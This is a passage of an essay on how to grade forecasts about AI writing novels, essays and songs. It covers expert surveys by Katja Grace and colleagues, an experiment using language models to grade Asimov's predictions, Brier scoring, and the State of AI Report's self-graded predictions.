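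The critic also graded other people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none who had made enough clear predictions scored above 10 percent. People with deep technical knowledge of their subjects did better. But the critic had picked them from memory because they had good records, so that comparison has the same selection bias as the famous prophecies.

A generous grader and a strict one may both be reasonable, because they have different uses in mind. A prediction that is ten years early can help somebody choose a field to study, but it can't help an illustrator decide whether to sign a five-year lease on a studio. Karnofsky's step from old, vague predictions to new, precise ones is harder to defend, because a 45 percent success rate for "something like this will happen some day" is weak evidence of the success rate for "this will happen by 2036".

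In early 2025 Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether language models could make grading cheaper, using one newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o was unreliable at finding the predictions and listed anywhere from 6 to 17 on different runs, despite settings meant to keep its answers the same. A newer model, o1, was more consistent and found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had identified. The automated grading agreed with Arb on 7 of those 10.

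That result is weaker than it looks, because the models graded more harshly at first and Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring their grades closer to Arb's. Agreement with Arb also doesn't show that the models were accurate if Arb's own grades are doubtful. Today's models would probably grade more consistently, but a person would still need to decide what counts as a near miss.

### What AI researchers expected

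Surveys of AI researchers avoid much of this trouble because everyone answers the same questions. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, including three kinds of writing or composing, and 352 responded. The typical respondent gave AI an even chance of success by the dates below.

| Task | Median date given in 2016 | Position in December 2026 | What the wording leaves open |
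|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Done by 2023 | Whether a program that detects AI text counts as a plagiarism detector |
| Compose and record a song good enough to reach the US top 40 | About 2028 | Arguably done | Whether the song has to reach the chart |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | Arguable | How much a person may help, and whether the book has to reach the list |

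AI could write a good student essay several years earlier than forecast. In 2023 Steffen Herbold and colleagues had more than a hundred teachers grade essays on 90 topics, and the teachers rated ChatGPT's above the students'. The students weren't the strongest competition, since they had posted their essays on a website where many learners of English ask for help. But a model that could write a good essay on whaling and the industrial revolution was clearly available by then. Plagiarism software looks for passages copied from elsewhere, which a model mostly doesn't produce. If the essay also had to get past AI detectors, the verdict on the forecast would depend on whether the essay had been disguised.

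The researchers defined a task as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, if it chose to. An AI song therefore doesn't have to enter a chart for the forecast to be correct. This makes the forecast hard to settle, because a song can miss the chart for lack of publicity or enter it because listeners are curious about AI. In August 2024, "Verknallt in einen Talahon" entered the German singles chart at number 48. Its creator had written the words and used Udio for the music and the voice, so a grader could count it as a machine's hit or object that the machine had composed only half of it.

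The bestseller milestone is harder still to judge. Self-published novels with a substantial amount of AI text have sold tens of thousands of copies, but people planned and edited at least some of them. The *New York Times* list also leaves out e-books sold by only one retailer, which excludes many novels on Amazon however well they sell. And if a well-known novelist had secretly used a model to write most of a bestseller, outsiders would not know that the milestone had passed. Even on a cautious view, the forecast of 2049 now looks much too late.

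Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, with 738 researchers, and in the autumn of 2023 with 2,778. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that AI would write a bestselling novel by about 2030, less than half the wait expected in the 2022 survey. They also gave even odds that by 2028 AI would produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a particular popular singer. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts repeatedly since 2025, but its early questions were more about topics such as driverless taxis and electricity use than about novels or songs.

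In 2016, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but household robots were still slow in 2025. That forecast was too early, while their forecast for essays was too late, as one would expect from people who still thought writing was harder than handling clothes. Scientific American had concluded from Asimov that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science-fiction writers imagine, but generative AI arrived sooner than even the experts expected.

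The surveys also have weaknesses. Only about one in five of the researchers invited in 2016 replied. Expertise in building models doesn't make someone a good judge of novels or the music business. Small changes in wording also moved the answers by decades. In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. That 69-year gap shows that respondents didn't have a firm date in mind.

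### What dates and probabilities add

A forecast with a date can be proved wrong. Gissing's Marian Yule thinks that some Edison will soon invent a machine that writes, and a defender can stretch "soon" to cover 130 years. A researcher's answer of 2026 for the school essay can't be stretched in the same way.

A median date in the surveys means that a task was judged equally likely to be achieved before or after it, so one task achieved early, such as writing an essay, proves little. If a set of medians is well judged, about half of the tasks should be achieved before their dates and half after, which can be checked once enough of the dates have passed. The count would need to allow for tasks that depend on the same advance, since a single good language model can accomplish several at once.

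Fixed scoring rules stop the grader from adjusting the standard after the event. A common one is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

*The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener from 1967, shows why this matters. Open Philanthropy recounts how Richard Albright graded its 100 technology forecasts in 2002. About 45 percent proved accurate, a rate close to Asimov's. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thinks that Kahn and Wiener meant to express 90 to 95 percent confidence. At 90 percent, their Brier score would be

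0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45,

which is much worse than the score for saying 50 percent every time. If they had said 45 percent, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.25. Karnofsky therefore has a point when he separates interesting predictions from overconfident ones, but somebody who had invested money on the strength of that 90 percent would have lost a lot of it.

Asimov's forecasts can't be given a Brier score because he stated no probabilities. Frey and Osborne stated probabilities but set no firm date by which to score them.

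The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, follows a stricter practice. Its authors have made 78 public predictions since 2018 and graded 69, publishing a reason for each verdict. They call a prediction partial if it was right in direction but missed a stated condition, such as a size or a named company. They give two success rates, one that counts only full hits and one that gives half credit for partial ones. The authors grade their own predictions, which is a reason for caution, but readers can see and dispute each verdict.

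The same treatment would turn Dahl's story into a forecast. It might read, "There is a 40 percent chance that at least half of a random sample of 1,000 novels published in English in 2030 will have AI text in more than a quarter of their passages, according to a named detector." Anyone could check it in 2031, and a forecaster who had written twenty like it would have a track record. But the forecast would leave out Knipe's contract and what happened to the writers who refused it.
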